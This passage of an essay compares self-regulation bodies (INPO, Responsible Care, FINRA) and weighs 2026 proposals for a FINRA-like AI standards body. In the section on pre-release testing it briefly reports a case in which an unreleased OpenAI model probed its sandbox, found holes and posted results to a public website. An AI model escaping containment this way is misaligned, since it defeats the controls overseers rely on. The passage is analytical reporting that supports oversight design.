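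The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can order a plant to close. Rees called it the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", according to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000). The paper reports that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

INPO's board consists of executives from the companies it inspects. This is a conflict of interest, although each executive also stands to lose if another company has an accident. INPO's reports are confidential, whereas Valencia's farmers settle their disputes in public. Confidentiality probably makes staff franker with inspectors, but it also means that people living near a plant cannot find out its grade.

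### Peach Bottom: years of warnings

The system's most revealing case is Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the plant's history in a letter to the company's board in January 1988.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 1984 | INPO finds declining performance and tells the chief executive |
| December 1985 | INPO gives the plant a 5; Pate calls its standards "unacceptably low" |
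| April 1986 | Pate meets the company's two top executives privately |
| October 1986 | INPO finds some improvement and gives the plant a 4 |
| March 1987 | The NRC orders the plant to shut |
| September 1987 | INPO gives the plant a 5 again |

The NRC acted because it had learned that operators were sleeping on duty. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) also blames managers at the plant and at headquarters for failing to identify and correct the problem. In the company's own interviews, interviewees alleged that operators had played video games and had rubber-band fights in the control room, and that on one occasion everyone in it had been asleep.

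The NRC's information came from six engineers whom the company had hired from General Electric to make its operators more professional. They first told the company's managers, who did not fix the problem, and then went to the NRC. INPO's inspectors had noticed poor supervision and bad attitudes for more than two years, but the worst problems came out only because the engineers worked alongside the operators every shift.

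Even after the shutdown, the company's leaders insisted that the plant was at fault. When INPO reported more problems in October 1987, the chief executive asked, in effect, why INPO was telling him this when he had just reorganised. Pate told the board that the company had disciplined operators and plant managers but apparently nobody at headquarters. He called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", and asked the company to give copies of his letter to the NRC, the insurer and the plant's co-owners.

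Austin (1988), the company's second-in-command, forwarded it to the NRC. He wrote that the company had tackled problems aggressively since 1984 but that senior management accepted full responsibility for failing to find their causes. He and the chief executive both left within months, and the NRC let the plant restart in 1989.

Peach Bottom had everything that might make peer pressure effective: expert inspectors, a bad grade and a chief executive who heard the criticism in person. The insurer had also been entitled to INPO's reports on the plant since November 1984. None of this changed the company enough while the reactors were running and earning money. The leadership changed after the NRC shut down the reactors and Pate presented the whole record to people who could remove the executives. INPO could perhaps have written to the board in 1986, but without a shutdown the directors would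 have had less reason to listen.

### Better performance, and who deserves the credit

American nuclear plants have improved greatly since INPO began. In the early 1980s a typical reactor had six or seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year and produced about 63 percent of the electricity it could have produced at full power. By 2007 most plants had no such shutdowns in a year, and the median plant produced more than 91 percent. Workers' collective radiation dose had fallen to about a seventh of its earlier level.

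These improvements were also profitable. An INPO executive told Camacho (2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*) that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. INPO's 2007 budget was about $800,000 for each of the country's 104 reactors. If we ignore inflation and the cost of carrying out its advice, INPO would have paid for itself by preventing one shutdown per reactor every twelve years. The private benefit in the compliance condition was therefore large, and INPO often had to persuade companies to do something profitable.

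It is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. The NRC tightened its rules on training and control rooms after Three Mile Island, so both it and INPO were pressing the same plants to improve. About a dozen reactors also closed between the late 1980s and the late 1990s, and because some of them were poor performers, their closure raised the industry average.

Ownership also changed from the late 1990s, when many states opened their electricity markets to competition and almost half of the country's reactors passed to companies that sold power in those markets. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that deregulation and the mergers that came with it raised reactors' output by about 10 percent, mostly through shorter outages. This explains part of the rise in running time but much less of the fall in emergency shutdowns, because most of that fall came before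 the sales began.

A comparison with plants outside INPO would help, but there were none. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that this problem is common in concentrated industries, where almost every company joins such a scheme at the same time. Camacho mentions a 1998 MIT study in which researchers modelled INPO's effects and credited it with fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. Such a model shows that INPO could have produced the improvement, but does not rule out the other causes.

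Shutdowns and running time are also imperfect measures of safety. A company that puts off an inspection keeps its reactor running, so its figures look good as long as nothing breaks.

### Davis-Besse again

That happened at Davis-Besse, the plant where the valve had stuck in 1977. In March 2002 workers found that years of corrosion from leaking boric acid had opened a hole the size of a football through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than a centimetre thick still held back the very high-pressure cooling water.

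The NRC had wanted the plant to shut for an inspection by the end of 2001 but agreed to let the owner wait until February. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2004 that the NRC should have caught the corrosion and had relied on inaccurate and incomplete information about the plant. INPO's inspections had not stopped the corrosion either. A government regulator offers little backup to industry self-regulation when the same company records and reassurances mislead both the regulator and the industry's own inspectors.

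INPO, which calls the episode a defining moment, sent every plant an account of what had gone wrong. In 2004 the industry adopted eight principles of safety culture, such as encouraging a questioning attitude, and inspectors now look for these on each visit. This was a reasonable response, although a questioning attitude is much harder to grade than a maintenance record.

### The start-ups that have not joined

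INPO developed among utilities that ran similar large reactors, but many of the companies now designing small reactors are start-ups that have never run a nuclear plant. Camacho reported that in April 2026 only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors, Natura Resources, belonged to INPO's programme for suppliers. Another, Oklo, hoped to join that year. An adviser to a third, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit because the NRC had not yet decided how to oversee very small commercial reactors.

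This is less alarming than it sounds, because many new reactor companies have only designs so far, and INPO was already talking to a dozen others. But an accident at a newcomer's plant could hurt the old utilities whether or not the newcomer had joined. The newcomers also have reason to be wary of joining. Devanney, a critic of INPO, describes it as a monopoly controlled by the big utilities, with no reason to weigh the cost of its demands. He says a plant's dues are about as large as its liability insurance premium. An inspectorate run by established companies could also keep out competitors, as Friedman thought doctors' licensing boards did.

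The NRC's chairman has defended plans to reduce inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. The cuts seem risky, because INPO's influence at Peach Bottom depended on the NRC's power and willingness to intervene.

### Responsible Care: a code without inspectors

Bhopal damaged the reputation of chemical companies that had nothing to do with it. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. According to King and Lenox, the industry's polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, which had about 180 members, therefore made a programme called Responsible Care a condition of membership.

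Members accepted ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes set no targets for what these practices should achieve. The pollution code, for example, required a continuing reduction in waste but did not specify how much, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result.

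The association could expel a persistent offender but had not done so when King and Lenox wrote. Competition law discourages rivals from punishing one another, so the association relied on meetings where leading companies could press and advise the laggards. A board member called this a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

King and Lenox thought such a code might lead companies to learn from one another and feel ashamed of falling behind. Alternatively, careless companies might join for the reputation and do little, since outsiders could no longer tell them from the careful ones.

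### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox tested this with the federal Toxic Release Inventory, to which factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. They followed 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect from its size and products.

Large, well-known companies were more likely to belong, probably because they had the most reputation to lose. Companies that polluted more than similar companies were also more likely to belong. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. Their relative emissions scores fell behind by 0.045 a year, which over six years would add up to about a third of the typical spread between companies.

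After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement in total emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. The industry as a whole cut its toxic emissions by nearly half over the period, so chemical companies could evidently reduce pollution, but the programme's members did not lead that reduction.

The comparison is hard to interpret because companies chose whether to join. If those with the hardest pollution problems joined, they might have improved slowly anyway. To address this, King and Lenox also compared each company with itself before and after it joined or left. The estimated effect was still negative but no longer statistically significant. This test depended on the few companies that joined or left, so it could easily have missed a real effect in either direction.

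Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for factors that made a company more likely to join Responsible Care but did not affect pollution at the plant they were studying. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, so its plant in Louisiana is more likely to enter the programme, although nothing has changed in Louisiana. If many plants that enter for such reasons become cleaner than similar plants outside the programme, the programme is probably the cause. They also used whether a company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed to predict whether it would join.

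Their working paper, which covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, found no reduction in pollution per employee, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a 2 percent fall to a 12 percent rise. The version they published in 2013 covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies. It found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent, which would cancel about four years of the industry's average progress.

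The two versions differ, which is a reason not to rely on the exact figure. The method also fails if a company applies what it learns from cleaning up in New Jersey to its operations in Louisiana, or if the association's old members differed from other companies in ways the data do not capture. But none of the three sets of estimates so far shows that the programme reduced pollution, and that finding seems fairly safe.

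Responsible Care may have done better at preventing accidents. In a companion paper, also from 2013, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found that membership reduced a plant's accidents by roughly two-thirds. Members had a selfish reason to put more effort into preventing accidents, since an explosion makes the news and hurts the whole industry, while a steady release of solvent rarely does either.

The programme also seems to have protected members' share prices. Michael Barnett and Andrew King found in 2008 that an accident at one chemical company had tended to lower other chemical companies' share prices, and that this effect weakened after Responsible Care began. Investors may have been right to trust the industry more if accidents were becoming rarer, but some of their trust was probably undeserved when it came to pollution.

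In 2002 the association began to replace self-assessment with compulsory certification by outside auditors, which made it harder for a company to join and do nothing. But the company pays the auditors, and they check whether it has the required management system, not whether its emissions are falling. Both pollution studies end before the change could have had much effect, so they are evidence against only the old programme.

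### Why one worked better

The two programmes differed in almost every respect that might matter:

| | INPO | Responsible Care before certification |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Visiting teams, including staff of other utilities | Each company assessed itself |
| What other members learned | Every plant's grade | Mostly what companies reported about themselves |
| Strongest sanction | Suspension, with loss of insurance likely; never used | Expulsion; never used |
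| Membership | Every operator; 27 companies in 2007 | About a tenth of the companies in King and Lenox's sample, though a third of the facilities |
| Government | The NRC could shut a plant and drew on INPO's work | Agencies enforced pollution law but not the code |
| Competition | Little until the late 1990s | Considerable |
| Private gain from compliance | Large | Often small |

Comparing only two industries cannot establish which of these differences mattered most. King and Lenox suspect that self-regulation needs penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and gain nothing by sparing or ruining it. The Peach Bottom case supports their view, because the company resisted well-informed insiders for years. It also suggests that a small membership and frank grades are not enough alone.

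Inspection was probably necessary, though. If Philadelphia Electric had assessed itself, its board would have had no record of ignored warnings. The chemical association could hardly have punished a polluter even if it had wanted to, because it did not know which members were polluting more than they admitted.

The oil industry later tried to copy INPO. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 people and causing an enormous spill, INPO's leaders explained their methods to the presidential commission investigating the disaster. The commission's *Safety is not proprietary* called for the industry to transform its safety culture and for stronger government oversight. In 2011 the industry opened a Center for Offshore Safety, but put it inside the American Petroleum Institute, its main lobbying group. INPO does not lobby for nuclear power, saying this would damage its objectivity.

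### What might carry over to AI

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded a joint safety body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023. Its *Advancing frontier AI safety and security* lists three tasks for the Forum: identifying best practices, advancing research, and helping companies, governments and others share information. These tasks do not include inspecting or penalising members, so in that respect the Forum is closer to Responsible Care than to INPO.

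Simpson and colleagues are optimistic, based on the comparison with aviation and nuclear power, that such bodies can use companies' own expertise without burdening them too heavily. They address five recommendations to industry consortia and two to national regulators, so they evidently do not expect the companies to manage alone. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of this kind of comparison, finds similar optimism among researchers who study nuclear safety rules for lessons about AI. It describes one proposal in which private firms under public supervision would audit companies' governance and security, while a public body would test the models.

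RAND, a research organisation, compared seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear and chemical plants. It is more doubtful about voluntary commitments because of competitive pressure and the companies' inconsistent approaches. Competition is probably the biggest obstacle to copying INPO. A utility lost no customers when it lent an engineer to inspect a plant in another state, but an AI company that let a rival's engineers study its unreleased model would give away its most valuable secrets. Someone other than a rival would therefore have to do the inspecting.

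The small number of frontier AI companies helps, because their chief executives all know each other and can be embarrassed in front of their peers. The companies are also likely to share the blame for an accident, as the utilities did. But American AI companies face no regulator with the NRC's power to shut down an unsafe operation. They also don't usually lose money when a model is dangerous, whereas a utility could lose $10 million each time a reactor shut down automatically. An AI institute would therefore often have to ask companies for precautions that lose them money, which INPO did less often.

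### Insurance as a regulator

Insurers could supply some of the missing pressure. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that a well-designed insurance requirement would make frontier AI companies more careful. He works for a company that insures AI, though he says it did not fund the research.

Insurance can also make people careless, since someone else pays for the damage. Economists call this moral hazard. The company described earlier is worth 500 and saves 7 a year by skipping a safety test. Skipping it adds 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of an accident that does 10,000 of damage. Without insurance, this added risk costs the company at most 0.5 a year on average, because it can't lose more than the 500 it is worth.

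If the law makes the company insure the full 10,000 and the insurer can tell whether it ran the test, skipping the test raises the fair premium by 10, so the company runs it. If the insurer cannot tell, the premium is the same either way, so the company skips the test and no longer risks even the 0.5. A requirement to insure only 3,000 would fail even if the insurer could tell, because skipping the test would raise the premium by just 3.

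Trout expects an insurer's efforts to reduce losses to outweigh the carelessness that insurance encourages, but mainly for catastrophes that harm people other than the company's customers. Customers already punish a company for routine faults, but they do much less to prevent a disaster that has never happened. He also thinks the founders of AI companies tend to be overconfident, and that competition for market share leads them to spend too little on safety research that would also benefit their rivals.

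Trout proposes a narrow requirement to insure against the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally, one specialised mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, would cover the few major developers. Competing insurers can win business by underpricing risks or asking few questions, but a single mutual would have no reason to. It could also afford expert inspectors and safety research. The law would bar a company from meeting the requirement through a pure captive, an insurer it owns itself, because the risk would stay with the company. Clear rules making developers liable without proof of fault would also help. Trout does not expect the market to produce any of this unless governments intervene.

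The nuclear mutual resembles what Trout has in mind, and it could use INPO's grades to identify dangerous plants before they had accidents. An AI insurer would need a comparable inspectorate, since serious accidents are too rare to show who is careful. The main objections Trout recognises to his plan include pricing, the insurance lobby and the danger that insurance would displace preventive regulation. Peach Bottom raises another, since an insurer with access to INPO's reports did not get that plant to change.

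Some disasters are also too large to insure. Under the Price-Anderson Act, an American nuclear operator carries $500 million of liability insurance, and if an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors have to contribute. This gives each owner another reason to care how the others behave. The arrangement can pay out about $16 billion, but in 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at more than ten times that.

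An insurer that can pay at most 16 billion has no financial reason to charge more for a risk of losing 200 billion than for an equal chance of losing 16 billion. It is in the same position as the company worth 500, but with a higher limit. A government could raise the limit by acting as insurer of last resort and charging companies for the cover, but it would have to estimate the risk itself. If an AI disaster would leave nobody able to claim or pay, insurance would be useful only if the insurer's inspections happened to prevent the disaster. A regulator would need the power to ban the activity that could cause it.

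## The private regulator of American brokers, and the plan to copy it for AI

American stockbrokers also police one another, but they have less choice about it than the chemical companies had. Almost any firm that trades securities for the public must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body funded mainly by its members' fees. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members, and can fine or expel those that break the rules. The SEC approves the rules and can overturn the penalties.

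A broker that FINRA expels has to close, whereas a company expelled from Responsible Care could have gone on making chemicals. That power separates a self-regulatory organisation from a voluntary club, and it is why several people who run AI companies proposed copying FINRA in 2026.

### From a discount to a legal duty

In the 1930s stock exchanges already disciplined their own members, but thousands of dealers traded elsewhere, "over the counter". A Senate committee reasoned that supervising these dealers directly would take a much larger Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) with many more branch offices. The Maloney Act of 1938 instead let dealers form associations to do most of the supervising, with the SEC overseeing them. William Douglas, then the SEC's chairman, wanted the government to hold its power in reserve, like a shotgun "behind the door, loaded, well oiled, cleaned, ready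 for use". The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered under the Act in 1939.

Dealers did not have to join the NASD at first, but members could sell to each other at wholesale prices and had to charge outsiders what they charged the public. If members sold a share to each other at $19.50 and to everyone else at $20, a member could resell it at $20 and make 50 cents, while an outsider would make nothing. Most dealers joined for the discount. Congress made membership compulsory for nearly all of them in 1983, and in 2007 the NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA.

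*AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) describes how FINRA works now. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and a budget of $1.3 billion, almost as large as the SEC's. The SEC requires a majority of FINRA's directors to be independent of the industry. A minor rule change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. A major change first needs public comment and the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. A member that loses a disciplinary case can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

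### The missing odd eighths

The NASD also owned a market, Nasdaq, which it had launched in 1971. Nasdaq was an electronic system on which dealers posted the prices at which they would buy and sell a stock. The gap between the two prices, called the spread, was the dealer's gross profit. Prices moved in eighths of a dollar, so a dealer could offer to buy at $20 and sell at $20⅛, a spread of 12.5 cents.

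The economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported in 1994 that dealers almost never used odd eighths (⅛, ⅜, ⅝ and ⅞) in their 1991 quotes for 70 of 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks, including Apple. Quoting only in quarters kept the spread at 25 cents or more. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them at unchanged quotes therefore lost at least $250 to the spread, compared with $125 at the smallest possible spread of 12.5 cents.

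Christie and Schultz could not explain the pattern by trading volume or other factors that normally affect spreads, so they asked whether the dealers were colluding. Other economists, including Merton Miller, replied that prices in many markets cluster on round numbers without collusion. A dealer also had little to gain by quoting a better price, because brokers sent many orders to a favoured dealer who promised to match the best quote. These arguments are reasonable, but they do not explain why dealers changed their quotes so suddenly after newspapers reported the finding on 26 and 27 May 1994. On the 27th, dealers in Microsoft, Cisco and Amgen began using odd eighths, and average spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half. In Microsoft and Apple, the two stocks for which Christie, Schultz and Jeffrey Harris checked individual dealers' quotes, almost every dealer changed at about the same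 time.

The Nasdaq dealers had solved a collective action problem at investors' expense. Each could have won some business by undercutting the rest, but all of them earned more if nobody did. According to the SEC's report of August 1996, dealers telephoned anyone who narrowed a spread to complain, and sometimes refused to trade with him. Valencia's farmers also watched each other and scolded cheats, but this protected a canal they shared, whereas the dealers' policing kept prices up for customers who had no part in the arrangement.

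The SEC found that the NASD had seen evidence of the practice by 1990 and had not investigated it properly. Dealers had too much influence over the NASD's committees, including those that disciplined dealers. The SEC censured the NASD, which agreed to spend an extra $100 million on surveillance and enforcement over five years and to give people from outside the industry at least half the seats on its boards. The NASD had already moved regulation into a subsidiary separate from Nasdaq, and it later sold Nasdaq. In 1997 new SEC rules made dealers display customers' orders when those orders offered a better price, and spreads on the affected stocks fell by roughly 30 percent. Dealers paid about $1 billion to settle a lawsuit by investors.

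This went on while every level of the system was in place, including compulsory membership, expert staff and a federal overseer. Two academics were able to expose it because the quotes were on record for anyone to count. The nuclear institute keeps each plant's grade confidential, so nobody could do the same there.

### Brokers who offend again

FINRA also runs a free online database of advisers' histories, which the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used to follow every registered financial adviser in the United States from 2005 to 2015. In a 2019 paper, they found that about 7 percent of advisers had a record of misconduct, and that the share was more than 15 percent at some of the largest firms. Roughly a third of those with a record had offended more than once. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

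Firms did punish misconduct. About half of the advisers involved lost their jobs, but 44 percent of those found another in the industry within a year, often at firms that already had many offenders. Misconduct was more common in counties with many elderly or less educated people, who are perhaps less likely to look up an adviser's record. The records are an imperfect measure because they include complaints that a firm may have settled to avoid the expense of fighting them, and leave out misconduct that clients never noticed.

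FINRA could bar more of these people than it does. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) collects the complaints. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the firms that fund it, and Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, thinks its fines are so low that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. If proper compliance costs a firm $4 million a year, and neglecting it brings a $10 million fine every five years, neglect saves the firm $2 million a year. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", it labelled none, though a consultancy that works for securities lawyers counted at least 13 that seemed to qualify.

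Neither the brokers' private regulator nor the SEC caught Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme, the largest fraud of the period. The NASD and then FINRA regularly inspected the brokerage of Madoff, a former chairman of Nasdaq, but he ran the scheme through an investment advisory business that FINRA had no authority to examine. The SEC did have that authority, and an outside analyst had given it detailed warnings.

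### The case for keeping it

None of this shows that direct government regulation would work better, and some evidence suggests it would not. The SEC supervises investment advisers itself, and in the early 2010s it inspected about a tenth of them each year, while FINRA inspected about half of its brokers. FINRA's fees explain much of the difference, because they free it from having to ask Congress for money. According to Thomas, the SEC has compared private regulation with the alternatives and consistently concluded that the private regulator's expertise, flexibility and low cost outweigh the risk of capture by the industry. The SEC has a reason to favour this conclusion, since it would otherwise have to take over the work, but the gap in inspections supports it.

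FINRA's powers face a constitutional challenge. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, the government may not hand its authority to a private body unless a public agency stays in control. FINRA tried to expel Alpine Securities, a Utah broker, through a fast procedure that would have closed the firm before the SEC could review the decision. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that Alpine would probably succeed in arguing that expulsion before SEC review violates the doctrine, and it barred the expulsion until the SEC had a chance to review it. The court did not decide whether FINRA as a whole is lawful, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

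The ruling is narrow, but it could cause problems for an AI regulator built the same way. Closing a broker can usually wait for a review, but a dangerous AI model might have to come off the market within hours, and a private body may need a government official's approval before it can order that.

### Three models for an AI regulator

On 14 July 2026 Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published his plan for a standards body modelled on FINRA. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* sets out the terms. Frontier AI companies would at first voluntarily hand over a model up to 30 days before release, and the body would test it for deception and for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", the government could require every frontier model, American or foreign, open or closed, to pass them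 before being offered in the United States. Most of the board would be independent. The body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew.

The companies had a selfish reason to like the idea. In June the government had frozen Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure to follow. A predictable 30-day test is easier to plan around. Hassabis also expects the "frontier" label to carry prestige, so that companies will want to be tested. They may, but a model gets the label for being powerful enough to need testing, so the label rewards capability and is little indication of safety.

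A few weeks earlier, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed something firmer in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Any system trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to undergo outside testing in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if it found the risk unacceptable. Either a public agency or private firms authorised and inspected by the government could do the testing.

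Sam Altman of OpenAI preferred a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* describes his plan as a forum led by the United States that would certify both countries and companies, and use access to frontier models and markets to make them comply. This addresses a gap in the other two plans. As Kahn points out, a test for entry to the American market would bind a foreign company that wants American customers, but not a government that builds an AI model for its own army.

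The plans of Hassabis and Amodei are more alike than the comparisons with FINRA and the aviation agency suggest. FINRA mostly checks how firms behave, and does not test each product before it goes on sale. Hassabis wants a body owned and funded like FINRA to do roughly what the aviation agency does with a new aircraft. The two men differ over who would have the power to refuse approval, and how soon they would have it.

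Thomas had worked out the legal version in April. Congress would create a supervising agency, and the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' existing safety group, would become the self-regulatory organisation. Congress would require every company above certain thresholds of computing power, revenue and research spending to join the Forum. If a model scored above a set level on a test of biological risk, its developer would have to submit further tests before releasing it. A company that released the model anyway would face a fine and the model's suspension, and the agency could sue if the Forum failed to act.

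He argues that compulsion removes the penalty for being careful. Suppose a month of testing costs a company 10 in delayed sales and 40 in customers who leave for rivals that skipped the test, and that the faults it catches are worth 15. A company that tests alone loses 35. If all its rivals have to test too, it keeps those customers and gains 5. So the company would refuse to test alone but could still support a law that made everyone test. Thomas reads Anthropic's decision to drop its own guarantee about new releases in roughly this way. But the company avoids losing the 40 only if the law covers every rival its customers might go to.

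### The federal version stalls

For a while the government seemed interested. Three days after Hassabis published, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent body to vet AI models with the industry's input (reprinted in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the proposal, under which the SEC would have overseen the new body, as it does FINRA. Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised Hassabis's idea. David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, generally opposed regulating technology but thought the idea better than direct government regulation of frontier AI.

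*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the proposal got no further than a draft executive order, which failed to win enough support inside the administration. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had advised Trump against new regulation, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia also opposed it, according to *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026). The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it did anything more.

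Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already in talks, and OpenAI confirmed their joint work on 15 September. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three meant to go ahead without government oversight. They had tentatively named the new body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. According to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which relays more of that report, the authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, certify auditors and spell out how companies should carry out their existing promises. The working group had not decided whether the authority should run tests itself, since a small office in the Commerce Department already does some. Candidates under discussion for the top posts included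 the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, though nobody had yet approached some of them.

On 29 September Trump and six companies, including Meta and Nvidia, signed a separate accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The accord brought in the two companies whose leaders had resisted a regulator. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as companies policing themselves, which may have made it easier for those two to sign. The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

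By early December there was no public sign that the Standards Authority had opened. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei had gone back to asking Congress for a law requiring risk assessments, testing and auditing. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that his proposal was poorly received outside his own company.

### What the Standards Authority would lack

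The three companies took FINRA as their model, but the body they were planning in September had few of the features that give FINRA its power:

| | FINRA | Hassabis's plan, July 2026 | Standards Authority, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for almost all brokers | Voluntary, then a condition of selling in the US | Undecided |
| Strongest penalty | Expulsion, which closes the firm | A ban on releasing the model in the US, once tests are compulsory | Not set out |
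| Public overseer | The SEC | The US government | None |
| Board | Majority from outside the industry | Majority independent | Not settled |
| What it checks | Firms' conduct and records | Models before release | Possibly models; also incident reports and auditors |

Without compulsory membership or an overseer, the authority would be a voluntary club. Common rules for reporting incidents would still help even if nobody enforced them, much as pilots' reports do. But the founders could leave, and if three companies split the costs equally, one that left would take a third of the budget with it. A typical FINRA member pays far less than a thousandth of FINRA's budget and cannot stay in business if it leaves.

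A regulator can succeed even if membership starts out voluntary. The NASD was voluntary for 44 years, and it grew because dealers outside it could not buy at wholesale prices. An AI body would need a similar incentive to join, such as insurers, cloud providers or government departments that deal only with members. No such incentive appears in the September reports. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, quoted by Kahn, understood the practical case for starting with a voluntary system but said there had to be "a clear and precise roadmap" for making it compulsory. He also wanted independent auditors to check whether companies had met the standards.

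Expulsion might be hard to use even if a law allowed it. If FINRA closes one of its 3,000 brokers, clients will find another. Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen members, each with considerable political influence, and closing one could disrupt thousands of businesses that rely on its models. He thinks the small number also helps, because an agency can watch a dozen companies much more closely than the SEC can watch thousands of brokers. Both points seem right, and they suggest that an AI regulator should rely on suspending particular models, which it could do without shutting down the company.

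A test before release would also come too late for some dangers. Kahn recounts how, during internal testing, an unreleased OpenAI model spent an hour finding holes in its sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep it off the internet. It then used them to post its results on a public website. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, would therefore require access to models that companies use only internally. They want companies to commit money and access together for several years, so that none can quietly withdraw either one.

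They also doubt that anyone can yet certify a model as safe. Testers have no settled methods, and a model's developer may change it after the test. It is clear whether a price quote is on an odd eighth, but two competent testers can disagree about whether a model is dangerous. Nguyen and colleagues would instead certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring. These are easier to check, but Responsible Care's auditors also certified management systems, and their certificates were little evidence of whether emissions were falling.

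### Rules written by the leaders

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him as agreeing that AI needs guardrails but objecting to who would write them. The three founding companies already have lawyers, security teams and contacts in government, while a start-up would have to hire them. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) makes the related point that Amodei wanted to regulate a race his own company was winning. Gomez and the start-ups are competitors with their own interests, but the Nasdaq affair is a good reason to take the charge seriously.

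Thomas replies that training a frontier model already costs billions of dollars, so the cost of complying with safety rules would hardly keep anyone out. Thomas also argues that the companies already influence AI policy through private lobbying, and that a formal process with public comment would at least let outsiders see that influence. The first reply works for direct competitors of the big three, provided the thresholds stay high. The second depends on an overseer who can reject a self-serving rule, and the Standards Authority would not have one.

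Nguyen and colleagues think a regulator's source of funding matters more than who sits on its board. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and many of the ratings proved far too generous. Nguyen and colleagues would have neutral funders pay to define what "safe" means, the industry pay for shared testing equipment, and public-interest organisations run the evaluations. This would probably reduce the conflict of interest, but it gives up some of FINRA's financial advantage, because somebody outside the industry has to keep paying.

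The conflict is sharpest over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Testing before release matters most for these models because a regulator cannot recall copies that thousands of people have made, whereas it can order a company to switch off a model that runs on the company's own computers. Hassabis warned in July that open-weight models could have dangerous biological abilities within 18 months. But they are also the cheapest competitors to the products that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic sell, and these three companies would be deciding when such models become too dangerous to release. According to 李, most open developers would probably escape the first round of assessments, and the authority itself would set the benchmarks that determine when a model needs one.

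## AI companies built to put a mission before profit

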